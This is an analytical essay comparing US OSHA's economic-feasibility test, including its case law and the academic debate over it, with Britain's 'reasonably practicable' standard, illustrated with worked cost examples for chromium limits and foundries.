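A firm cited for violating a standard can argue that the standard is infeasible, first before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission and then in a federal court of appeals. Judge Gibbons confirmed this for the Third Circuit in *Atlantic & Gulf Stevedores, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission* (1976). OSHA had cited companies that unloaded ships in the port of Philadelphia because almost none of their longshoremen wore hard hats. The companies had supplied the hats, put up signs and put reminders in pay envelopes. They said that if they sent men home for refusing to wear them, the rest would strike.

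Gibbons thought employers could still plead infeasibility after the sixty-day limit for challenging a new standard, because they might discover the problem only after trying in good faith to comply. The court accepted that a strike was likely, but these employers lost because they could refuse work to men who would not wear the hats, and there was no evidence that they had ever done so.

The lead decision described two versions of the defence. A firm can argue that the limit is technologically infeasible in one of its operations, which is easier if OSHA had little evidence for that operation or had conceded that workers there would need respirators. A firm can also argue that the standard has proved infeasible for its whole industry, which is much harder. To show that the technology does not exist, the firm must be typical of the industry, or large enough to prove that it has tried everything.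 To show that the cost is too high, it must prove from its own experience that no employer could afford to comply.

Either argument can defeat a citation but leaves the standard in place. To change the standard, employers have to petition OSHA for a new rule. OSHA can often decline, though the D.C. Circuit suggested that a court might order it to act if events had shown the standard to be infeasible, because the standard would then have lost its legal basis. A successful petition would give everyone lasting relief, but OSHA makes rules slowly, and a new one would probably come too late for a firm that cannot pay for ventilation now.

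### Whether a firm can plead poverty

Under the lead decision, a firm cannot normally defend itself by showing that it lacks the money. The D.C. Circuit said so in a footnote, and it follows from judging cost across the industry. But one sentence in the opinion suggests otherwise, describing a company's duty as installing controls to the limits of technical knowledge "and of its own financial resources". OSHA quoted that sentence in 1981, but then described its policy as allowing respirators where engineering controls are technologically infeasible. The narrower reading, that lack of money is normally no defense, fits the rest of the decision better.

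For noise, however, OSHA itself was prepared to consider a single firm's finances. Its noise standard, one of those it adopted in 1971 without a hearing, requires "feasible" engineering or administrative controls where noise is above a set level, usually 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. It allows earplugs and earmuffs only for the noise that remains after those controls. In its field manual at the time, OSHA told inspectors to consider cost only if it would "seriously jeopardize the financial condition of the company".

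The Review Commission rejected that policy in *Continental Can Company* (1976) because it was too hard on firms that could pay. Continental made metal cans at 79 plants. Enclosing about 6,300 noisy machines would have cost about $33 million, while its ear protection programme cost $100,000 a year, and both sides agreed that the programme worked. Continental did not claim that the expense would endanger it. The Commission nevertheless ruled that OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits and prove that the controls were economically feasible, and it threw out the citations. It worried that a company made to spend without limit on noise would have less to spend on hazards that kill.

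The Supreme Court's cotton dust decision undermined this reasoning, and the Commission abandoned it by two votes to one in *Sun Ship, Inc.* (1982). A blacksmith at a Pennsylvania shipyard had been exposed to nearly one and a half times the permitted dose of noise. A muffler for his grinder and a wooden workbench with clamps would have brought him just under the limit for about $2,500, and the yard's sales exceeded $100 million a year. The Commission held that controls are generally infeasible if they would seriously jeopardise the cited employer's own long-term profitability and competitiveness. To win, OSHA had to prove either that the controls would not do so, or that the employer could not afford them because it had lagged behind its industry in protecting workers.

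This allows an employer to argue that it cannot afford to comply, but the defence is limited. The Commission said it would first consider whether more time would solve the problem, and it expected few noise cases to raise a serious question of cost. If OSHA proved its case one machine at a time, the employer could also try to show that the same controls throughout the plant would cost too much, since it might be able to afford one $2,500 repair but not fifty.

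The Commission reached its test by analogy with the cotton dust decision, but that decision was about the profitability of an industry, so the analogy alone does not explain why the Commission looked at the individual employer. A better explanation, which the Commission had given in *Continental Can Company*, is that nobody had ever considered whether any industry could afford the noise standard. Without a finding on that question, nothing supported a presumption against the firm. Chairman Rowland, dissenting in *Sun Ship, Inc*, concluded instead from the same history that questions of this size belonged in rulemaking. He thought every noise case would now become a small rulemaking with too little evidence to decide it.

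A foundry could have used the *Sun Ship, Inc* defence if it was poor because its largest customer had gone bankrupt, but not if it was poor because it had put off buying ventilation until prices rose. Under the lead decision, it cannot plead its own poverty in either case. The *Sun Ship, Inc* approach helps the unlucky firm but protects its workers less, and it requires someone to decide why the firm is poor.

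Even in 1982 the law was unsettled. A month before the *Sun Ship, Inc* ruling, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had upheld the older cost-benefit test for noise, and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission openly declined to follow that ruling. The Commission and the D.C. Circuit also read *Atlantic & Gulf Stevedores* differently. The Commission had read it as letting an employer prove that a standard was not economically feasible "as to him", while the D.C. Circuit cited it for the stricter rule that a firm may use its own accounts only as evidence about all firms.

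### A firm too important to lose

The lead decision made one exception, for a firm whose collapse would wreck its industry's competitive structure. This defence might succeed for one of four smelters but would be hopeless for one of several hundred foundries, so two firms with equally bad finances could get different results because one has fewer competitors.

The exception follows from the industry-wide test, but it weakens one reason for that test, which was to keep a firm from profiting from its own neglect. A large firm that has spent nothing on ventilation could argue that its closure would hurt customers, and this would be true whether or not the firm was to blame. The court did not say whether a firm that had neglected to prepare could use the defence. It would make sense to require such a firm to show that more time would not save it, and that no new owner would keep the plant running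 as a separate competitor. Otherwise firms in a small industry would have less reason to prepare for a standard than firms in a large one.

### Where there is no standard

Many hazards have no OSHA standard. For these, the Act's general duty clause, section 5(a)(1), requires every employer to keep its workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Courts have limited this duty, too, to feasible measures. The Third Circuit held that an employer is responsible for hazards created by its workers' misconduct only if "demonstrably feasible measures" would materially reduce them. In *Atlantic & Gulf Stevedores*, which followed that case, OSHA argued that specific standards should demand more of employers than the clause does, but Gibbons applied the same test to both. In 1981 another appeals court took "feasible" under the clause to mean economically and technologically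 capable of being done.

The clause applies to each employer directly, and OSHA has not held a rulemaking on what the industry can afford. A cited firm therefore does not start with an industry-wide finding against it, and the dispute is over what that firm could have done. The clause is more flexible than a standard but less predictable, since an employer may not learn exactly which precautions it had to take until after an accident.

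In July 2025 OSHA proposed to narrow the general duty clause for inherently risky work such as professional sport and stunt performance. Employers would not have to remove a hazard if doing so would fundamentally alter the activity or end it. The proposed exception depends on the nature of the work, so a firm could not use it just because a precaution was expensive or its competitors did not take it.

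## Is the survival of an industry the right limit?

Judges apply the feasibility test because Congress wrote it into the Act, so they do not have to decide whether it is a good test. Law professors debate that question. In *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), Masur and Posner studied one OSHA rule and one from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and concluded that feasibility analysis leads to both too much regulation and too little, and that it has no place in government. In a blog post with the same title, Posner added that feasibility analysis should appeal to neither supporters nor opponents of regulation.

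The test's leading defender is David Driesen of Syracuse University. In *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005), he argued that agencies should regulate as strictly as they can without causing widespread plant shutdowns, which he calls the feasibility principle. In *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), he answered Masur and Posner's objections, but conceded some of them and gave the principle only qualified support.

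Driesen's principle is close to OSHA's test of economic feasibility but not identical. He counts closures because workers lose their jobs, while the courts look at whether the industry and its competitive structure survive. OSHA accepted a lead limit that it expected to close many small foundries, because they had so little of the industry's capacity. The closures would have hurt the foundries' workers but hardly affected customers. An agency that cared mainly about jobs might have chosen a looser limit.

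### Small costs for many people

Driesen's main example is a $10 million rule that would save one worker from a painful death from cancer. If the industry sells a million television sets a year, it can recover the $10 million by charging $10 more per set, and Driesen would impose the rule. If the rule would instead close much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, he thinks an agency can reasonably refuse to impose it, although he also thinks it rational to put the worker's life first. An agency that compared only the cost of compliance with the value of a life would treat the two cases alike, and would probably reject the rule in both because American agencies usually valued a life at less than $10 million.

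Masur and Posner object that higher prices are a real loss to consumers. People who pay more for regulated goods have less to spend on food, transport and raising their children, and OSHA does not count this loss when it decides whether an industry can survive. *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman 2016) quotes their conclusion that an agency should not issue a rule that barely reduces a risk and costs consumers a great deal, even if no plant would close.

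Driesen answers that prices often change and people mostly adjust without noticing. Manufacturers often find cheaper ways to comply, so the predicted price rise may never happen. He also cites psychological research suggesting that, beyond a certain minimum, buying more things does little for happiness. He concludes that costs spread this thinly "simply deserve no weight" beside the harm to someone who gets cancer.

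Waisman, who also defends feasibility regulation, points out that this goes too far. If the aim is to promote overall well-being, as Driesen says it is, taking a dollar from each of 100,000 people is still a loss of $100,000. Small costs also add up. A shopper may not notice one rule that adds $10 to the price of a television, but fifty such rules would add $500. Driesen accepts that Congress could usefully review the combined cost of a regulatory programme, but he would not make agencies do so for each rule.

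Waisman thinks the better justification is fairness between individuals, and he uses OSHA's limit for hexavalent chromium to show how it works. Reducing the limit from 10 micrograms per cubic metre to 5 cut a worker's annual risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. OSHA valued a life at $6.8 million, so the reduction was worth this much to each worker:

(1/769 − 1/1,521) × $6.8 million ≈ $4,400

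The stricter limit cost an additional $112 million. Waisman expects that millions of consumers shared this cost, each paying less than $100. On some plausible assumptions, the total cost exceeded the total benefit. Waisman still thinks the stricter limit was right, because no consumer lost nearly as much as each worker gained.

This is a better argument than Driesen's, but it works only if customers pay the cost through higher prices. Where imports keep prices down, the cost falls on a firm's owners and perhaps its workers, and some of them may lose far more than $100. An industry's ability to raise prices therefore affects the fairness of a standard as well as the industry's chances of survival.

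Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, also rejects the claim that the test has no moral basis. He takes feasible risk reduction to mean reducing a risk as far as possible without ending the activity that causes it. In earlier work, which Waisman describes, Keating argued that we may fairly expose people to a serious risk if they also stand to gain from it over time. His example is drivers, who endanger one another about equally and benefit about equally from being allowed to drive. A chrome plater gets a wage, but does not expose the people who buy the chrome to anything like the same danger. That is a reason to demand more precaution in the plating shop than a simple comparison of total costs and benefits would support.

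### Closed plants and lost jobs

If the test is meant to protect jobs, plant closures are an imperfect measure of job losses. Masur and Posner argue that a firm may close a plant but transfer its workers, or dismiss workers but keep the plant open. They think agencies that care about jobs should estimate job losses directly. They also doubt that job losses matter much, because most people eventually find other work.

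Driesen replies that losing a job does lasting damage. People lose colleagues and the sense that effort is rewarded, and studies find that their well-being stays lower even after they are working again. He cites government surveys from 2001 to 2007 in which plant closures accounted for 43% to 49% of job losses among long-term employees. Closures are also easier to predict than other job losses. A plant that cannot cover its costs will probably close, but one that sells a little less may cut wages or dividends instead of staff. An agency forecasting job losses directly would first have to estimate which plants would close.

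The survey figures also support Driesen's opponents, because more than half of the job losses happened without a closure. Driesen concedes that the measure misses these losses, but says agencies usually estimate them as well. The objection is a good reason to add a forecast of other layoffs, but not to prefer a cost-benefit analysis that counts only the cost of compliance, since that would include no job losses.

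### Two disagreements over hexavalent chromium

The chromium rule was one of Masur and Posner's two case studies, and Driesen took these estimates from their article. The ranges reflect different assumptions about cancer risk, the value of preventing cancer, and how much to discount future costs and benefits. An agency could find OSHA's chromium limit either too strict or too lax.

| Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Benefits ($ million a year) | Costs ($ million a year) |
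|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60–1,587 | 1,762–1,815 |
| 0.5 | 57–1,496 | 996–1,033 |
| 1 | 53–1,382 | 552–570 |
| 5 | 36–896 | 273–282 |
| 10 | 25–584 | 165–170 |
| 20 | 13–288 | 109–112 |

If the highest estimates of the benefits are correct, a limit of 1 microgram is worth about $830 million more than it costs, compared with about $623 million for OSHA's limit of 5. An agency that wanted the largest net benefit would choose 1, and by that standard OSHA's limit was too weak. If the lowest estimates are correct, even a limit of 20 costs around $100 million more than it is worth. The agency would then reject all six limits, and OSHA's rule was much too strict.

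OSHA did not have to decide which estimates were right, because economic feasibility does not depend on benefits. Driesen argues that this gave the agency clearer guidance than cost-benefit analysis could have. He notes that even Masur and Posner could say only that the best limit was probably between 1 and 10.

But Driesen makes OSHA's decision sound simpler than it was. He writes that OSHA thought any limit below 5 micrograms would destroy at least one industry, but OSHA was more cautious in the passage of the rule that Waisman quotes. A limit of 1 microgram would have cost electroplaters 2.7% of their revenue, or 65% of their profit. OSHA thought this was unlikely to eliminate electroplating but could change the industry's competitive structure. To stay profitable, electroplaters would have needed to raise prices almost three times as fast as usual, and the older and less profitable ones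 might not have managed it. OSHA also doubted that enough workplaces could physically reach 1 microgram. So the limit of 5 depended on several judgments, and another official might have made any of them differently.

Ignoring an uncertain benefit is also a doubtful way to deal with the uncertainty. The highest estimate of the 5-microgram limit's benefit is about 25 times the lowest. If the true figure is near the top, a stricter limit would have prevented many workers' deaths at a reasonable cost. OSHA reached a clear answer by leaving that possibility out of its decision.

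### Rich and poor industries

Waisman reports that Masur and Posner claim feasibility analysis produces too much regulation where an industry's profits or revenues are high, and too little where they are low. For example, suppose two industries have the same number of workers and the same risk of disease, and $8 million a year of ventilation would prevent the same number of deaths in each. The first industry earns $200 million a year and the second earns $5 million. If neither can raise its prices, OSHA can require the ventilation in the first but probably not in the second, whose workers would then remain at the same risk as before.

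Driesen objects that Masur and Posner assume what they need to prove, because they define overregulation and underregulation by comparing costs with benefits. This is a fair criticism of their terms, but the example does not depend on those terms. Even without comparing costs with benefits, a reader might wonder why workers in the poorer industry should get less protection.

Driesen's more practical reply is that if one industry on a river cannot afford to clean up its pollution, the agency can make the others clean up more, and the river may end up just as clean. This approach does not protect factory workers, because better ventilation at a smelter does nothing for workers at a foundry a hundred miles away.

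Waisman argues that stopping at the point of feasibility makes sense if the industry does more good than harm, because going further would close it. But OSHA does not normally ask whether an industry does more good than harm before deciding that it must survive. Waisman cites an earlier book by Posner and Matthew Adler for the opposite view, that a sufficiently harmful industry should go bankrupt. In the power press case, Judge Gibbons left open a similar possibility, but only for an extremely dangerous activity with little social value. Driesen also worries about under-regulation, and says that Congress can pass a stricter law for a particular substance. For workplace hazards, the test's defenders answer this objection less well than any other.

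The problem can also affect workers in rich industries. OSHA usually sets one limit for a substance across all industries, and Driesen notes that the Third Circuit accepted this practice when it upheld the chromium rule in 2009. Courts judge feasibility for an industry as a whole so that its weakest firm does not determine the limit, but under a single limit the industry least able to comply can still limit protection in all the others. OSHA can avoid this by setting separate limits, as it did for small foundries in the lead standard, though each one requires more evidence and leaves some workers with less protection than others.

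Masur and Posner point out that OSHA's freedom to decide what counts as an industry makes the results even less predictable. Driesen shows that cost-benefit analysis has the same problem. When a federal appeals court overturned EPA's ban on asbestos products in 1991, it first described a rule that would cost about $2 million to $4 million per life saved, a range that covered nearly all asbestos products. It later condemned EPA for spending $43 million to $76 million per life, a range that covered only asbestos pipe.

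### Where to stop

An agency that wants to avoid "widespread" closures has to decide how many closures count as widespread. In the other rule that Masur and Posner studied, which limited pollution from 158 paper mills, EPA chose an option it expected to close two mills and rejected stricter ones that would have closed four or nine. The idea of feasibility doesn't explain why EPA should accept two closures but not four.

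Driesen admits that this took judgment. He suggests that Congress could remove the doubt by fixing a percentage, such as 10% of plants, which would be no more arbitrary than setting a speed limit at 55 miles an hour instead of 65. He also points out that agencies often expect no closures, and can then choose the strictest option. Any test will look vague if critics study only hard cases like the paper mills and the electroplaters.

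Supporters of cost-benefit analysis must also decide how strict a limit should be. They might tighten it until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth, or accept any limit whose total benefits exceed its total costs. According to Driesen, Cass Sunstein, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, preferred a more flexible test, that costs should not grossly exceed benefits. At OSHA's value of $6.8 million for a life, the $10 million television rule fails the stricter tests but might well pass Sunstein's, since its cost is less than one and a half times its benefit. Sunstein's test would still stop OSHA from making an industry spend a very large sum to save very few people. The feasibility test would allow this if the industry could afford it.

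His version still requires a dollar value for a life, and Driesen thinks the usual way of finding one hides a moral choice. Economists estimate it from how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. Studies of workers without a union would justify a value of $2.6 million, while studies of women in unions would justify $42.3 million. Researchers could instead ask a woman how much she would accept to die of cancer, and she might refuse any amount. Under the feasibility test, OSHA does not have to name a value, but its rules still imply one. If OSHA requires $50 million of ventilation to prevent two deaths, employers spend $25 million per death prevented. It may require far less spending per death in an industry with thinner profits.

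Masur and Posner also observe that the order of rules can change the result. An industry that has just paid for one standard has less money for the next, so workers may get less protection from the more important hazard if OSHA reaches it second. Driesen replies that order matters in cost-benefit analysis too. He imagines a $100 million rule to stop factories from sucking fish into their water pipes. In a polluted river, the rule saves five million fish worth $10 each, so it fails. After other rules have cleaned up the river, the same pipes would kill 20 million fish, so the rule passes. This is a good example, but it shows only that both methods have the defect.

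Finally, Driesen argues that Congress made a reasonable choice, and that a democracy should settle such questions by law instead of leaving them to economists. This argument explains why OSHA should follow the Act, but does not show that Congress chose the right limit. It is also weaker if Justice Rehnquist was correct that Congress wrote "to the extent feasible" to avoid choosing. Driesen calls the principle one rational norm among several, and admits that it provides no way to weigh a death from cancer against 10,000 lost jobs.

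### What happened after OSHA issued its standards

The dispute would be easier to settle if OSHA regularly checked its predictions, but it seldom has. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, compared some of OSHA's forecasts with what later happened. Its 1995 report, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, found OSHA's methods generally credible but identified two main weaknesses. OSHA paid too little attention to new technology that might control hazards better or more cheaply, and it did not collect systematic information about the results of its rules. An agency that overlooks a cheaper control will overestimate the cost of a standard, and may then choose a weaker limit when the industry could have afforded a stricter one.

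According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the mills' efforts to comply with the cotton dust standard reduced crippling respiratory disease from 20% of the workforce to about 1%. OSHA had forecast that about 13% of yarn workers would still have respiratory disease, counting even the mildest cases. The figures may not measure the same thing, but they don't suggest that OSHA exaggerated the benefits.

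Other results are harder to interpret. Deaths from dust fires and explosions in grain handling fell by nearly 60% after OSHA's 1987 standard, and deaths from collapsing trenches fell by about 35% after a 1989 standard on excavation. The Office of Technology Assessment calls these declines strongly suggestive, but warns that OSHA's influence is difficult to separate from other changes, such as the shift of workers out of manufacturing and precautions that employers would have taken anyway.

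Driesen cites research finding that environmental regulation had slightly increased employment overall, and says that the job losses predicted by industries rarely happen. That evidence may not apply to OSHA's standards, and one industry can suffer serious losses even when overall employment rises. Still, it suggests some scepticism is warranted when an industry predicts its own ruin.

American cotton textiles and primary lead smelting both survived for many years under their standards before declining. The textile mills have lost most of their jobs since the 1970s, but the steepest losses came in the late 1990s and early 2000s, long after the deadline for dust controls. By 2005 governments had phased out the import quotas that OSHA's contractor had counted on. Foreign competition is a much more likely cause of these losses than the dust standard, though the cost of controls may have made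 some old mills close sooner.

The last primary lead smelter in the United States, at Herculaneum, Missouri, closed in 2013, more than thirty years after the D.C. Circuit upheld OSHA's lead standard. Its owner, Doe Run, blamed the cost of meeting federal limits on lead in outdoor air. EPA sets those limits under a different law, which, as Driesen notes, requires it to protect public health regardless of cost. The lead industry had operated under OSHA's feasible standard for decades, and its last primary smelter closed after a dispute over a standard with no feasibility limit.

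### Years of rulemaking

Workers get no benefit from a well-chosen limit until OSHA issues it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined why OSHA's standards take so long. Experts and officials told GAO that the main reasons were additional procedural requirements, changes in OSHA's priorities, and the demanding standard that courts apply when they review its rules. The fastest standard in the report took 15 months. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a quarter took ten years or more, and OSHA needed about 50% longer than EPA.

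Some of the delay remains unexplained. The slowest standard, for scaffolding, took 19 years, and GAO's witness told the Senate that it did not necessarily make sense for it to have taken so long. According to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, she explained that OSHA would invest in one rule and then turn to another, often after a change of administration, without recording why. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that Congress set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards GAO studied, and that OSHA finished those nine in half the time on average. Congress may have chosen urgent or simple cases, but the difference suggests that OSHA can work faster when it has to.

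GAO's figures stop at 2010, so they leave out the silica rule. According to Weaver's *GAO to OSHA*, OSHA had been working on that rule since 1997. OSHA issued it in 2016, so it took 19 years, as long as the scaffold standard. The chromium rule took 12 years.

The feasibility test contributes to these delays. OSHA has to study every affected industry, and a court may send it back to study some of them again, as happened with lead. Replacing the test with cost-benefit analysis would not obviously help, because OSHA would still need to know the cost of controls and would also have to put a value on every illness and death they prevent. Driesen reports that EPA largely gave up using its main power to restrict toxic substances after the 1991 asbestos decision required it to analyse the costs and benefits of every alternative to a ban.

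OSHA's record cannot show which method is slower, because presidents since Reagan have ordered agencies to prepare cost-benefit analyses of their major rules. OSHA therefore prepares these analyses even for toxic substances, where the result cannot justify a weaker limit. The White House then reviews the rule, and one witness at the Senate hearing said this review could take from a few months to a few years.

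## The British test, applied measure by measure

Section 2(1) of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty covers any hazard at work from the first day of business, even if no rule has been issued for that hazard. In the United States, workers may wait years for OSHA to finish a standard.

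Under this test, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The employer has to consider each measure separately, so a foundry may have to install a £50,000 fan but not a £5 million furnace. Nobody first studies whether foundries in general can afford the fan.

### A mine roof in 1949

The test predates the Act and is usually traced to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, Mr Edwards was walking along an underground roadway when a section collapsed and killed him. His widow sued the Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

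The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The legal charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the failure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of avoiding it, and had a defence only if that burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have, and the court found for the widow.

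Thirty-two years later, Justice Brennan read "feasible" in the American Act as "capable of being done", which is close to the meaning Asquith rejected. A British employer can therefore argue that a precaution costs far too much for the safety it adds, but an American employer cannot.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act left the burden of proof on the employer. Once the prosecution has shown that an employer failed to ensure safety, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This matters most when nobody is sure what a measure would cost or achieve, because an employer who cannot resolve that uncertainty loses the case.

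The European Commission still thought that the phrase "reasonably practicable" let employers avoid responsibility too easily. A 1989 European directive on workers' safety contained no such qualification, so in 2005 the Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice. Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007) reported that the court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. According to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the court held that the directive did not require states to make employers liable without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause breached the directive.

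The British regulator, HSE, announced the ruling under the title *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007). In *Being reasonable* (2007), McDonald read the ruling more narrowly, as a failure by the Commission to argue its case clearly, and thought the matter might not end there. His reading fits the holding better, because the court rejected one badly argued challenge to the test and did not find that the test protects workers as well as any alternative would.

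### Which costs an employer may count

Judges have left most of the details to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator under the Act. Its guidelines for inspectors date from 2001 to 2003. HSE (2025) now calls them historical and is reviewing them, though it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable. The guidelines are only the regulator's view of the law, but they are much more detailed than anything the courts have written.

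An employer may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it. It may also count lost output, such as when a new guard slows a machine. It must subtract any savings. It cannot count costs that fall on other people or the price of a deluxe version, which HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* calls "gold plating". The employer's ability to pay is not a cost of the measure, and HSE tells inspectors to ignore a firm's size and finances because the regulator must give employers "a level playing field".

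A shutdown is often the largest cost. If a plant has to stop solely to install the measure, the employer may count the lost business as a cost. But when that loss is a major reason for not acting, the employer should show that it could not do the work during a planned stoppage, such as one for maintenance.

HSE also distinguishes lost production from delayed production, which matters for AI developers who object that safety work would delay a release. HSE's example is an offshore platform. The oil stays in the field while the platform is shut, so the operator can still sell it later and may count only "interest" on the delayed income, plus some extra operating costs. Suppose a month's shutdown moves £10 million of sales to the end of the field's life, ten years later. At HSE's rate of 3.5% a year, the delay costs about £2.9 million, less than a third of what the operator might otherwise claim.

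HSE does not say how to treat customers who leave for a rival during the shutdown and never come back. Since business losses from a shutdown count, a firm could reasonably include those sales if it proved they were permanently lost. It would be harder to include sales that a firm loses because its rivals skip the same precaution and charge less. HSE allows only costs necessary to carry out the measure, and the rivals have the same legal duty, so their failure to comply is a reason to inspect them. The checklist mentions market share only as something a company may lose after a major accident.

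### How much is gross

To compare cost with risk, HSE puts a money value on the deaths, injuries and illnesses that a measure would prevent. The employer may omit the measure if its cost divided by this benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE has never published a formula for the factor. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

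HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn circular for inspectors of major hazards, used a cost-to-benefit ratio of at least 1 or 2 as the threshold for rejecting a safety measure when risks were close to broadly acceptable. ("ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) For risks on the edge of intolerable, the threshold was at least 10. Beyond that edge, no cost calculation can justify the risk. So the British test can require an activity to stop, whereas an American standard that would end an industry is almost always infeasible.

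HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 in 2003 values. Multiplying this by 10 gives the most that the company might have to spend, about £93,000. The sum is small for preventing a disaster because the explosion will probably never happen.

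HSE's illustrations are hard to reconcile because the result depends heavily on the probability of an accident. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's introduction for new staff, says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. At the chemical plant's odds, and counting deaths alone, the checklist's method would justify spending only about £500,000. The £1 million is obviously proportionate only if the explosion is much more likely than that.

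Lawyers also disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. A discussion among safety practitioners, *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, points out that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, left out the word "grossly" when it interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a 1954 mining case. The law firm Burges Salmon argues that the test should be whether a measure is proportionate, given the level of risk. The firm proposed this test to a government review of nuclear regulation, which recommended substantially the same one in 2025.

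The UK government promised instead, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports the Centre for British Progress's assessment that only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations had made significant progress and that some clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late.

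The nuclear reforms also take a broader view of delay. The UK government has told regulators to treat time as "a clear risk factor in its own right", and it plans to let the nuclear regulator consider climate, national security and economic growth. HSE's checklist counts delay only as a cost to the employer. The nuclear reforms also count the effect on the country, which has to wait for low-carbon electricity. That gives a reactor builder an argument that an ordinary factory does not have for leaving out a precaution.

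### The two tests point by point

| | US economic feasibility | British reasonable practicability |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the duty binds | Every employer that the standard covers | Every employer, for all hazards at work |
| When it starts | On the standard's deadlines, after a rulemaking | At once, and it grows as knowledge and technology improve |
| What the test compares | The cost to an industry with what that industry can bear | The cost of a measure with the risk it removes |
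| Who has to prove it | OSHA for the industry, then an employer that claims it cannot comply | The employer |
| A firm that cannot pay | May have to close, unless its loss would wreck the industry's competitive structure | Has to take the measure anyway |
| Rivals that do less | Domestic rivals must meet the same limit | The rivals' conduct is no excuse, and they have the same duty |

Like the US general duty clause, the British duty is less predictable for employers than a published standard, but British workers do not have to wait for the regulator to finish a study of their industry.

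Neither law guarantees that rivals will comply. An American standard at least gives inspectors one figure to enforce at every plant. British inspectors may have to repeat the weighing at each site, so two competitors could get different answers about the same measure, especially when its value is close to the limit.

### One ventilation system and two foundries

Suppose a rich foundry and a poor one each have 20 workers who breathe a carcinogenic dust, and both sell the same amount of metal. The rich foundry earns £1 million a year. The poor one has heavy debts and earns £40,000. Ventilation would cost either of them £300,000 to install and £20,000 a year to run, and would last ten years. Ignoring interest, that is £50,000 a year. It would cut each worker's annual risk of fatal cancer from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. HSE's checklist values preventing a death from cancer at £2,673,600, so the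 annual benefit at each foundry is:

20 × (1/2,000 − 1/10,000) × £2,673,600 ≈ £21,400

The cost is about 2.3 times the benefit. The ventilation would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with a disproportion factor of 3, both British foundries have to install it. The rich foundry loses 5% of its profit. The poor one goes from a profit of £40,000 to a loss of £10,000 and may close. With a factor of 2, neither would have to install the ventilation, though the rich foundry could easily afford it.

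In America the result depends on the other foundries. Suppose OSHA is considering a limit that requires this ventilation, the industry has 100 foundries of the same size, and none of them can raise its prices. If 90 are rich and ten are poor, the ventilation costs 5.5% of the industry's profit. The limit is probably feasible, so all 100 would have to meet it, even if the ten poor ones closed. If ten are rich and 90 are poor, the ventilation costs 37% of the industry's profit and 90 foundries start to lose money. OSHA would probably have to choose a looser limit, and the ten rich foundries could then do without the ventilation too, unless OSHA set a separate limit for them.

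The American test can also require more than the British one. If the dust were less dangerous and the same ventilation prevented only a tenth as many deaths, the cost would be about 23 times the benefit, so neither British foundry would have to install it. In the mostly rich American industry, OSHA could still require the ventilation. Each worker would avoid a risk of about 1.8 in 1,000 over a 45-year career, which OSHA could well find significant. If it did, the poor value for money would be irrelevant. The British test therefore protects workers better in a poor industry, but the American test does so in a rich industry when each life saved costs a great deal.

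In Britain, the poor foundry might still be allowed to omit the ventilation, though not because it is poor. HSE lets an employer consider how long an existing plant will last and how much more it costs to add equipment to an old building than to design it into a new one. If the poor foundry will close in four years, it has to spread the £300,000 over four years instead of ten. The ventilation then costs £95,000 a year, about 4.4 times the benefit, and the foundry may omit it. A firm that has put off investment can therefore get some leniency for its old plant, and inspectors have good reason to doubt a closing date that would save the firm £300,000.

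### Rules and good practice for a whole trade

The United States and Britain both regulate whole industries as well as individual firms. The British test ignores the firm's finances, and much of what a British employer has to do comes from rules for its whole trade. Great Britain also has exposure limits, including the asbestos control limit, on which HSE has published its policy. HSE aims to base new regulations on what is reasonably practicable, except where an international measure requires something else. When HSE sets a rule on that basis, it weighs cost against risk once, for all employers. In the United States, the general duty clause applies to employers one at a time.

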